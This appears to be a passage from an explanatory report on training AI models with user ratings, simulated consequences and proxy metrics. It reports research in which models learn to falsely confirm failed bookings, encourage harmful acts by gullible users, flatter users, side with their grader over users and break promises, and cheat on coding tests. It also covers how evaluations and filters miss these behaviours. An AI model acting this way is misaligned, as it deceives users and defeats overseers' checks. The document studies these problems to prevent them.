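The experiment closest to the installation example involves travel bookings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In this test, a user asks for a ticket, but the chatbot's booking tool returns an error the user can't see. If the chatbot mentions the error, the simulated user tends to give a thumbs-down.

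Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training that rarely behaved badly at first. They repeatedly let it talk to the simulated users and trained it on the ratings. Within a few rounds, it was falsely telling users that their bookings had gone through. In other conversations, it questioned whether the trip was a good idea or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. A real traveller might discover the lie at the airport, long after rating the conversation.

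Another test used therapy-like conversations in which users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users were "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to pick them out from their background descriptions and encourage them, while still giving everyone else suitable advice. Williams and colleagues got similar results when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

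When 2% of users are gameable, a provider that checks a model by reading 50 random conversations has roughly a one in three chance of seeing none of those users. Average satisfaction won't reveal the harm either, because the harmed users give good ratings.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. They first mixed in data from existing safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public safety tests, which were already poor at detecting the problem. Training on user ratings often did not change the scores for sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with users) or toxic language, and when 2% of users were gameable, the scores no longer differed from the original model's.

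They also used another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking test, the filtering stopped the trained model from falsely reporting success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. An AI judge has more trouble catching this, because asking whether someone really wants to visit New York in bad weather can be good advice. The travel company's records would reveal both tricks, because the customer has no ticket in either case.

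These results come from simulated users, whose reactions depended on the researchers' prompts. Williams and colleagues didn't test real users, partly for ethical reasons. They describe another of their set-ups, in which harmful choices always led to good experiences, as unrealistic. They found similar increases in bad behaviour with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect is less likely to be a quirk of one small model. The experiments are good evidence that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but they don't show how common such harm is in products.

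Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because a model usually has no information about who will rate its answer. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but not tricks aimed at lonely or trusting ones. When users rate answers directly, the model can learn those targeted tricks too.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

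OpenAI had trained the update with an extra reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and had also changed how it used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

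OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

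The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because OpenAI uses thumbs ratings as one of the measures in such tests, and it had also trained the model on that kind of approval. An answer that pleases someone today but encourages a bad decision next week counts as a success in both the training and the test.

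But the episode is only a partial example of outcome blindness. Flattery is visible in the text, so testers sensed it and OpenAI could identify it within days without knowing whether anyone had quit a job on the model's advice. If an assistant wrote sensible letters but steered people towards low settlements, testers might not notice. The role of the thumbs ratings is also uncertain, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no test of the ratings alone.

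Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. These changes should help with problems that a careful reader can notice.

### How much of the flattery comes from ratings

Researchers have since examined whether human ratings cause sycophancy, and the 2026 evidence is more mixed than the GPT-4o episode suggests. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a condition for when training makes it worse. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be the answer's score from the reward model. For a small amount of training of strength k,

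change in the rate of agreement ≈ k · Cov(A, r)

The covariance is taken over the answers the model would give before this training. If answers that agree score higher on average, the covariance is positive and training makes agreement more common.

To check how often this happens, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring answer from more attempts increased sycophancy. On the rest, it reduced sycophancy, so the same selection process can also make a model more truthful.

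Under the Bradley–Terry model, which uses log-odds, a few cases in which raters overwhelmingly prefer a correction can outweigh many in which they slightly prefer agreement. This is a reason to collect some ratings from people who know the outcomes, since they would probably have stronger preferences.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the question rates the answer, as happens with user ratings, because that person may share the mistake. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one, and its data fit the conjecture fairly well. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers. It was 3.4 points in a dataset that used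 paid workers, and −2.3 in one that recruited people from five countries to study diverse values. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this is not a clean test.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreeable answers, often where agreement was appropriate, but they also found other sources of sycophancy. Adding a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, which is relevant to OpenAI's suspicion about memory. In a small training experiment, inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher with an AI judge instructed to value qualities such as supportiveness than with one whose instructions played those qualities down. Replacing human raters with AI ones therefore doesn't guarantee less sycophancy.

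The strongest evidence against blaming ratings for sycophancy comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which tested three open models at each stage of training, using three measures. Before preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed just after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

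Some sycophancy clearly comes from earlier training, including the example answers that developers choose, so a model would still flatter users if its provider removed every rating from its training. The results from Yang and colleagues give good reason to doubt that ratings are the main cause of sycophancy in general. But they don't show that live user ratings are a safe training target, because Yang and colleagues didn't study models trained repeatedly on their own users' thumbs ratings, which is what Williams and colleagues simulated.

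### Models that side with their grader

In Lang and colleagues' theory, a policy doesn't need any concept of a rater to get high scores. Some models now reason explicitly about the *grader*, the process that scores their answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a model does what it believes the grader rewards when its users or developers want something else.

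Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* if it gives the grader more weight than the users. To test for this, they trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred another. For the other copy, the preferences were swapped. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking. The swap matters because a model that learned only that graders like a style might reasonably assume that users like it too.

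The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a set of fictional EU laws. The results changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

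Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version of the model broke it 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they described one that rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A second test, which involved falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

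The 9% is worrying as well as the 87%. A provider that saw the model keep its promises under a grader that valued honesty might conclude that it was honest, even though much of that behaviour apparently depended on what the model predicted would score well.

Reward hacking, or raising the score in ways that don't serve its purpose, strengthened this tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests during another group's training. Its average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

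The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one company's model, and most of the tests in the study were short programming tasks. The graders were automated code checks rather than people rating conversations. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations for the trend, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found that none accounted for it well. It is unclear how much of this tendency survives the safety training that models go through before release.

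If the habit survives, outcome blindness makes it harder to correct. The standard remedy is to add training cases where the grader's preferences conflict with the developer's intentions, and to reward the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because a model that correctly predicts what the new grader prefers will score well without changing its habit. A provider that never sees an October file also may not know which confident, well-written claim summaries it should have marked down.

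## Rating answers after simulated consequences

A provider that can't get the October file could have a model make one up and show it to the rater. *Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, or RLHS, works roughly like this. Liang, Hu and colleagues proposed it in *RLHS* (2025) to fix a fault in RLHF: people rate an answer partly by how well they expect things to go, and the answer itself influences that expectation.

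In RLHS, the assistant talks to a user, who can be a person or another AI model. The user then acts on the advice, for example by buying a television. A *world model* predicts the result, such as the television being unable to play 3D films. The rater judges the conversation only after seeing this result. The assistant is then trained on the rater's preferences in the usual way.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

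Liang and colleagues define two ways to value an answer. Let z be the user's state of mind after reading it, and s the facts the user can't see. EU(s, z) is the utility the user can expect if the facts are s and the user acts on z.

Foresight value = average of EU(s, z) over the user's beliefs about s

Hindsight value = average of EU(s, z) over the world model's beliefs about s

The answer affects z in both cases because it influences what the user buys. With the foresight value, the answer also affects the beliefs about s that determine the score, so an assistant can gain by making the user too optimistic. This is deceptive inflation applied to predictions about the future. The hindsight value removes that gain, provided the world model's beliefs don't depend on the answer. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

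In one test case, a customer needs a television that plays 3D films. Sets A ($1,807) and B ($1,475) do, but the listing for set C ($953) doesn't include this information. The model trained on immediate ratings answered that all three play 3D films, and the customer bought C. The model trained with hindsight answered that C's listing didn't include the information, and the customer bought B.

Suppose the real chance that C plays 3D is 30%. A purchase scores −1 if the set doesn't play 3D. Otherwise, it scores the lowest price of a suitable set divided by the price paid.

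| Reply | Purchase | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sets play 3D | C | 1 | −0.4 |
| C's listing doesn't specify | B | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The false reply scores higher on foresight because the customer believes it, but lower on hindsight because the world model still gives C a 30% chance.

### Training in three invented settings

Liang and colleagues built three advice settings: a shop, a restaurant guide and an online course platform. Each had ten categories, such as kinds of product or cuisine. In each case, the assistant had a table listing the price and eight features of three options. The user had to ask about the features, some of which were unspecified, as with set C.

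Two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, played the assistant, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the rater and the world model. For each setting, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons in which the simulated customer consulted two assistants and chose the better service. They trained the assistant models on these comparisons with DPO and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model.

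True utility was scored with the formula from the television example, with a score of 0 for a customer who bought nothing. With PPO and immediate ratings, Llama-2-7B reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71, so at least 71% of its customers must have bought something unsuitable. Hindsight ratings lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18. With DPO, they raised true utility from −0.51 to 0.18. These improvements are large, but 0.18 is only slightly better than the score for buying nothing.

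Most of these results used "partial hindsight", in which customers learn only about the item they bought. The assistant could therefore still mislead them by omission. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the assistant described a suitable one at $950 without mentioning another at $770. The customer was satisfied because the simulated outcome didn't reveal the cheaper machine. "Oracle hindsight" gives the rater the full information, but it can only be used when somebody has that information.

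### What 200 people thought afterwards

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, with 200 people in 10 shopping scenarios. Half the participants used the version trained on immediate ratings, and half used the version trained with partial hindsight. Participants asked about products, received replies the models had generated earlier, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

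| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A provider that saw only the first row would rate the two models about equally. The other rows are strong evidence that simulated consequences can teach a model to give more useful advice to real people. But the purchases were imaginary, the study took about five minutes, and it covered only ten shopping scenarios.

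In a separate check with 30 people per scenario, the simulated customer's preference matched the majority's in all ten scenarios. This is encouraging, but a simulator that matched the majority only 74% of the time would still do so in all ten scenarios about one time in twenty.

### How wrong the simulator can be

Liang and colleagues claim that RLHS helps even when the world model is inaccurate. They tested this by using the assistant's own, much weaker model as the world model instead of Llama-3.1-70B. With PPO, true utility dropped from 0.18 to 0.12, which still preserved more than 90% of the improvement over immediate ratings.

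The television example shows why this is plausible. The honest reply has the higher hindsight value as long as the world model puts C's chance of playing 3D below about 85%. If the real chance is 30%, the world model can be badly wrong and still rank the replies correctly. Lies about a product probably often leave a similarly wide margin for error. The shop is also an easy test because the result of a purchase depends mainly on facts in a product table, so the world model doesn't have to predict how a company's staff will behave.

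The margins are much narrower for the insurer's claims assistant. Suppose the world model, like the rater in the earlier example, gives an 80% chance that adjusters inspect every car. Its simulations will then narrowly favour the confident version, with 86% of claims settled correctly. If the confident version also tells callers that "our adjusters check every car", a trusting rater might raise the 80% to 95% and expect 89% of claims to settle correctly. The world model's figure stays at 86% because that sentence isn't part of its input. This independence removes the reward for the reassuring sentence, but training still favours the confident version, which is the wrong choice if the real adjusters have stopped inspecting cars.

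Independence is also harder to maintain in claims work. A shop assistant's words affect the outcome through what the customer buys, but an adjuster acts on the claims assistant's summary itself, so a world model that predicts the adjuster's decision needs the summary as input. If the assistant writes "no injuries", the world model may generate a future in which nobody was hurt. A sensible precaution is to fix hidden facts, such as a cracked sensor or a sore neck, first and give them to the world model separately. Someone still has to decide how often each of these facts occurs.

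Rare harms are a problem even when nobody misleads anyone. If a particular harm occurs in one claim in a thousand, 10,000 simulated claims should contain about ten examples. A world model that always generates the most typical course of events will produce none, so the assistant will get no reward for preventing that harm.

Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings come closer to the ideal as the rater sees further ahead. If the rater sees N steps of consequences, what happens later can change the difference in value between two answers by at most

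γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount applied to each later step, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With monthly steps and γ = 0.9, looking seven months ahead instead of one cuts this limit by almost half. The theorem covers the error from stopping too early, which matters for the insurer because a simulation that ends with the body shop's bill leaves out the neck injury. It doesn't cover errors in what the longer simulation predicts.

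### Mistakes that training can find

Hiding each answer from the world model stops the assistant from persuading it. But over thousands of rounds, training can still favour behaviour that happens to do well because of the world model's mistakes.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies this mathematically. It calls a world model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another that actually does better. If policies can vary smoothly, any world model that doesn't rank them all equally must either match the real ranking exactly or get at least one pair backwards. Such a reversal may be tiny, or training may never reach it, so this doesn't prove that RLHS fails.

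The same work gives a condition that rules out large reversals. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the world model misplaces in any one step, and let each step be worth between 0 and 1 point. The world model and reality can't both reverse a ranking by more than ε points if

effective number of steps ahead < √(ε/δ)

With a 1% error per step and a tolerance of 1 point, this guarantees about ten steps. An insurance claim might have only five, which would allow an error of nearly 4%. But a world model in which adjusters always inspect cars, when real adjusters rarely do, has a far larger error.

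Calibrating a simulator once, before training starts, is probably not enough. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy learned that moving its hand into a lifting pose made the simulated box jump into its grasp. The researchers ran the faulty policy on the real robot, recorded what happened and retrained the world model on the recordings. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) reports a slower version of this problem in language models, where a fixed world model gave useful feedback early in training but became less reliable as the model being trained changed.

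### Simulated customers are too easy to please

RLHS also relies on a simulated user to act on the advice. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on the same 165 airline and retail tasks. A customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators tended to be politer, volunteer more details and complain less. They also rated the quality of the conversation too generously. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic simulators.

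A simulated caller of this kind might give the policy number, the speed of the crash and a full list of symptoms in one message, while a real caller may say "I'm fine" and hang up. Training with simulated callers like this does little to teach an assistant to ask about neck pain.

The errors also differ between groups. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulators were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An insurer could therefore get a good average result from simulated callers and still serve some real callers badly.

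There is good evidence that training with simulated users can work. *CollabLLM* (2025) rewarded answers for their effect on later, simulated turns of a conversation. In a study with 201 people, this raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of simulator matters a great deal. The researchers trained the same assistant with different simulated users and tested it on writing tasks with 283 people. People preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 58% of the time when the simulator had first been trained on messages from real users, but only 51% of the time when an ordinary model had role-played the user. In automated tests, making the simulator larger brought a significant gain only if it had been trained on real messages.

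This partly helps providers, since those that are allowed to train on their usage logs already have real users' messages. The messages would make the simulated caller more realistic, but they don't show what adjusters or body shops do after the call. General chat logs may not be enough even to simulate the caller. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, a small simulator trained on such logs was less realistic than most general models.

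### The records a simulator needs

Siddiqui and Perera (2026), in *RehearsalBench*, built a simulator closer to the insurer's situation. It models how often customers call a bank's contact centre, how long calls take, how soon callers give up and how many call again within 24 hours. They calibrated it on six months of one bank's call records, then checked it against the next six months and against a second bank. The records included no calls handled by AI voice agents, so they assumed a range of effects for such agents, based on surveys and other research.

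They then asked ten language models to forecast the effects of changes to simulated contact centres. On average, every model got the direction of each effect right. But the models predicted that an AI voice agent would cause about five times as many repeat calls as it did in the simulator, whose effects were partly assumed. An error of that size could easily reverse a choice between two assistants. The cautious claims assistant, for example, puts off a few callers with valid claims but finds more hidden damage, so a provider needs to know how large each effect is.

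The insurer would start calibration with a random sample of closed claims, including uneventful ones. Each record should link the assistant's summary to what the adjuster did, what the repair shop found and what the insurer finally paid. The 100 settled claims that could distinguish world A from world B would correct the world model's most damaging mistake. Assigning some callers to a version at random would also show how adjusters respond to each one. Rare harms require far more records. If a harm affects one claim in a thousand, the insurer would need about 3,000 claims for a 95% chance of including even one case.

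A less obvious flaw in closed files is that people complete them after they know the outcome. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a medical simulator whose patient profiles, taken from discharge summaries, include the final diagnosis. A claims simulator built this way might have the driver mention neck pain in March because it appears in the October file. The records therefore need dates, so that each simulated step uses only what someone could have known at the time.

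Simulation is useful even if an insurer can supply all this, because real files cover only the answers that callers received, and they arrive months later. A calibrated simulator can generate a consequence for a new answer immediately. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that simulation can reduce how much real data an agent needs. On an online shopping test, an agent trained on 80,000 steps in the original environment succeeded 65% of the time. One trained entirely in a learned simulator reached 63.9%, and adding 5,000 steps in the original environment raised this to 75%. The simulator itself performed competitively when trained on 2,000 to 10,000 recorded steps. Those steps were quick to collect because the test shop, unlike an insurer, responds to every click at once.

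The choice of records also determines whose outcomes the simulator can show. If the records cover only payments and reopened files, the simulator would leave out the other driver's months of physiotherapy.

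## Measures that stand in for outcomes

A provider that can't wait for the October file can use a measure that arrives sooner, such as the caller's rating or the adjuster's decision to keep the assistant's summary. This is a *proxy outcome metric*, a quantity that a company can observe early or easily and uses in place of the outcome. Unlike a simulated consequence, a proxy records something that happened. But it can improve while the outcome gets worse, and a model trained on it may learn to improve the proxy in ways that make the outcome worse.

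### From a rating to a recovery

| Measure | In the claims example | When it arrives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | The caller gives the call 5 out of 5 | Within minutes | The caller likes confident answers |
| Accepted output | The adjuster approves the summary | The next day | The adjuster is too busy to check it |
| Retained output | The summary is unchanged a month later | April | Nobody has looked at it again |
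| Completed task | The claim closes | Weeks or months later | The caller gave up |
| Business result | The insurer's final payment and costs | October | The insurer paid too little |
| Welfare | The other driver recovers and gets fair compensation | Often never | It depends on much besides the assistant |

Providers mostly see the measures at the top of this table, such as OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o. A software firm can usually record whether adjusters accept and keep the assistant's text, but only the insurer knows what it paid. Some suppliers charge for each case they resolve, which gives them a reason to define "resolved" broadly.

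A measure lower in the table isn't always better to use. The final payment also depends on the price of bumpers and the other driver's lawyer, so a company needs many more claims to detect the assistant's effect on it. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected lessons from 26 experts at online platforms and universities. They note that larger experiments can use measures that are less sensitive but closer to the goal. The table's order also doesn't hold when a business gains by underpaying someone, because a better business result then means lower welfare.

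### The surrogate condition

Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI companies did. A cancer trial that waits to see who survives can take years, so researchers often measure tumour size instead and call it a *surrogate*. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for when a surrogate can replace the outcome. Applied to AI models, it requires that someone who already knows the proxy would learn nothing more about the outcome from the model version. Write Y for the outcome, S for the proxy or proxies, and X for the facts of the case beforehand:

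P(Y | S, X, new version) = P(Y | S, X, old version)

Suppose an adjuster approves a summary without changes. The condition holds if the claim is equally likely to settle correctly whichever version of the model wrote it. It fails if the new version gets more approvals only because its summaries sound more certain.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, built a method on this condition that combines several proxies. It needs two sets of records. One comes from an experiment that records who got which version and what the proxies were, but not the outcome. The other contains older cases with both proxies and outcomes. The method has three steps:

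1. Use the older cases to estimate the average outcome for each combination of proxies and background facts, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].
2. Apply μ to every case in the experiment. The predicted outcome is the *surrogate index*.
3. Subtract the old version's average index from the new version's. The difference is the estimated effect on the outcome.

For this to give the right answer, the surrogate condition must hold, and the experiment must assign versions at random, or as good as randomly given the background facts. The two sets of records must also be *comparable*, meaning that the proxies predict the outcome in the same way in both. If the insurer's adjusters have stopped inspecting cars since the older cases closed, an approved summary no longer predicts the same outcome, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

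The two sets of records can't show whether these conditions hold, because neither contains both the version and the outcome. Athey and colleagues therefore tested the method on a Californian job training programme in which researchers had followed participants for nine years. In Riverside County, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that time. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict them from its early results, using an index built on data from three other places.

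| Early data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |

After 18 months the programme looked almost twice as effective as it eventually proved, and the index corrected nearly all of that error. But after three months the index was badly wrong, even though its 95% confidence interval was narrow, at roughly 0.5 to 1.7 points. Researchers needed the nine-year record to find out that 18 months of data were enough and three months were not.

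Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of proxies that have matched long-term results in earlier studies. That should work well for job training, where programmes resemble each other. It is less clear that it would work for language models, since a new version may produce the same proxy scores in a different way.

### More closed chats, fewer solved problems

Suppose the insurer also uses the model in its customer support chat and counts a chat as closed if the customer leaves without asking to speak to a person. The old version closes 60% of chats and the new one closes 80%. The insurer then phones customers to ask whether their problems were solved.

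| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Chats closed | 60% | 80% |
| Closed chats truly solved | 90% | 75% |
| Other chats solved | 50% | 50% |
| All chats solved | 74% | 70% |

The last row comes from 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 for the old version and 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70 for the new one. The closure rate rises by 20 points while the solution rate falls by 4 points. Perhaps the new version ends its answers so firmly that people stop asking.

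The surrogate condition fails here because 90% of closed chats are solved under the old version but only 75% under the new one. An index based on the old chats would use the 90% rate for both versions and predict that the new version solves 82% of all chats. To solve as many chats as the old version, the new one would have to solve at least 80% of the chats it closes.

More proxies can help. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait adverts, which get clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would probably reduce the error. In the support chat, the insurer could record whether customers come back within a week. Suppose that after a closed chat, 80% of customers with an unsolved problem return, and 5% of those with a solved one. An index that uses both closures and returns predicts that the new version solves 76%, which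 is much closer to 70% but still ranks the new version above the old one. Under the old version, nearly everyone who stayed away had a solved problem, and the index is calculated as if this were still true.

A hidden cause can produce a similar error. Customers with easy questions tend to close their chats quickly and get their problems solved, so closures and solutions go together even if closing a chat achieves nothing. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that surrogate estimates exaggerate the long-term benefit when they ignore such causes. In the worst case, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox, the proxy improves while the outcome gets worse.

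### How often proxies point the wrong way

It is easy to invent numbers that make a proxy fail, so it matters how often proxies fail in practice. The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. Sigerson and colleagues also report that in 95% of the Netflix experiments studied in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

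A surrogate index can also be a better target than short-term revenue. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a field test in which the effects estimated from an index were indistinguishable from the effects on actual 18-month revenue after the first month. Choosing whom to target by short-term revenue did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

However, Sigerson and colleagues list changes to content quality among the cases where reversals are more common. When Facebook removed some of its quality filters for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time had fallen by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. A new version of a language model nearly always changes the quality of the content, so the 95% figure from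 Netflix is probably too optimistic for language models.

The Netflix comparison was also easier than the insurer's problem. Platforms often want to know whether people will still be active in six months, and this week's activity is a natural early measure of that. The experts found this simple proxy hard to beat, but expected it to do worse for new products and for rare, one-off events such as travel bookings. Insurance claims are even rarer, and a settlement in October has no equivalent that can be measured after one week. The platforms' long-term measures are also mostly business results, so they don't measure whether users are better off.

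Proxies become less reliable once someone tries to raise them. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity goes up, but it no longer predicts day-60 activity as it did before. Reinforcement learning automates the search for such tricks. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few such experiments can show whether a proxy works.

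### Correcting a proxy with a random audit

A provider can correct a proxy without measuring every outcome. *Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines many easily obtained predictions with a small random sample of true results. The method uses the sample to measure the predictions' average error, then subtracts that error from the overall figure.

Suppose an AI judge reads 10,000 claim files and rates 85% as successes. Auditors then follow up on a random 200 of them. The judge had rated 84% of those 200 as successes, but only 70% were. The judge is therefore about 14 points too generous:

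corrected estimate = 85% − (84% − 70%) = 71%

The corrected figure also has an honest margin of error. For a 95% confidence interval, the margin is

1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors / 200 + variance of the judge's ratings / 10,000)

If the judge's only mistakes were to pass 28 failures, the margin is 4.9 points. The audit alone would give 70% with a margin of 6.4 points, so adding the judge's ratings makes the estimate noticeably more precise. The judge's ratings alone give 85% with a margin of 0.7 points, but that estimate is far too high. Nearly all of the 4.9-point margin comes from the audit, so having the judge rate another million files would hardly reduce it. Halving the margin would take about 800 audited cases.

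If the judge disagreed with the auditors on more than about 45 of the 200 cases, the audit would be more precise without it. Newer versions of the method give an unreliable judge less weight, but this needs enough audited cases to work. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that the correction can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few labels, and sets a minimum of 15 labels.

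The provider must also keep the audited cases out of the judge's training data, or the judge will do unusually well on those cases and its errors will look smaller than they are. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) calls such reuse "double-dipping" and shows with housing data that it makes confidence intervals too narrow.

Each new model version needs its own audit, because the judge may be wrong about it in a new way. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this on about 5,000 prompts and five versions of an assistant. They calibrated a cheap judge on one version, then used a small sample from each of the others to check whether the calibration still held. It held for three and failed for one, which they had deliberately made unhelpful. Confidence intervals based on the judge's raw scores missed the true value in all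 50 runs, while the corrected intervals included it about 95% of the time. The "true" values came from a stronger AI model, GPT-5, so the experiment supports the statistics but doesn't show that the method works with real outcomes.

For the support chat, an audit of 200 chats from the new version would detect the gap between the predicted 82% and the actual 70% more than 95% of the time. Showing that the new version is worse than the old one is much harder, because the difference is only 4 points. Using audits alone, the insurer would need about 2,000 audited chats from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

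### Why volunteered cases break the correction

The correction works because the audited cases are drawn at random. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is then right on average for any sample size. In practice, a provider may have to rely on whatever cases its customers choose to send.

Suppose the true success rate is 71%. Out of every 100 claims, 71 are successes, 14 are failures that the judge passes, and 15 are failures that it catches, so the judge's pass rate is 85%. If insurers are twice as likely to send in a success as a failure, the judge's average error among the volunteered cases is 8 points, and the corrected estimate is 77%. If they mostly send complaints, so that a failure is three times as likely to be sent in as a success, the average error is 27 points and the corrected estimate is 58%. Collecting more volunteered cases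 would narrow the margin of error without removing this bias.

Song and colleagues found that when the outcome affects which cases have labels, every method they tested gave biased results, including one that ignored the predictions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) offer a partial fix in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, using the judge's error rates separately for successes and failures. In both examples above, the judge catches 15 of every 29 failures, or 52%. It marks 15% of all claims as failures, so the real failure rate must be 15% / 0.52, or 29%. This gives the correct success rate of 71% whichever outcome the insurers send more of. But it works only if insurers choose cases by outcome alone. If they mainly send failures that the judge missed, because those turned out to be expensive, the 52% is wrong too.

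An audit can also stop being random by accident. Suppose the insurer picks 200 claims at random in March but returns only those that have closed by June. The other driver's neck injury will be missing, along with most other slow and costly claims. The insurer should choose the claims before anyone knows how they will end, and then follow every one until it closes.

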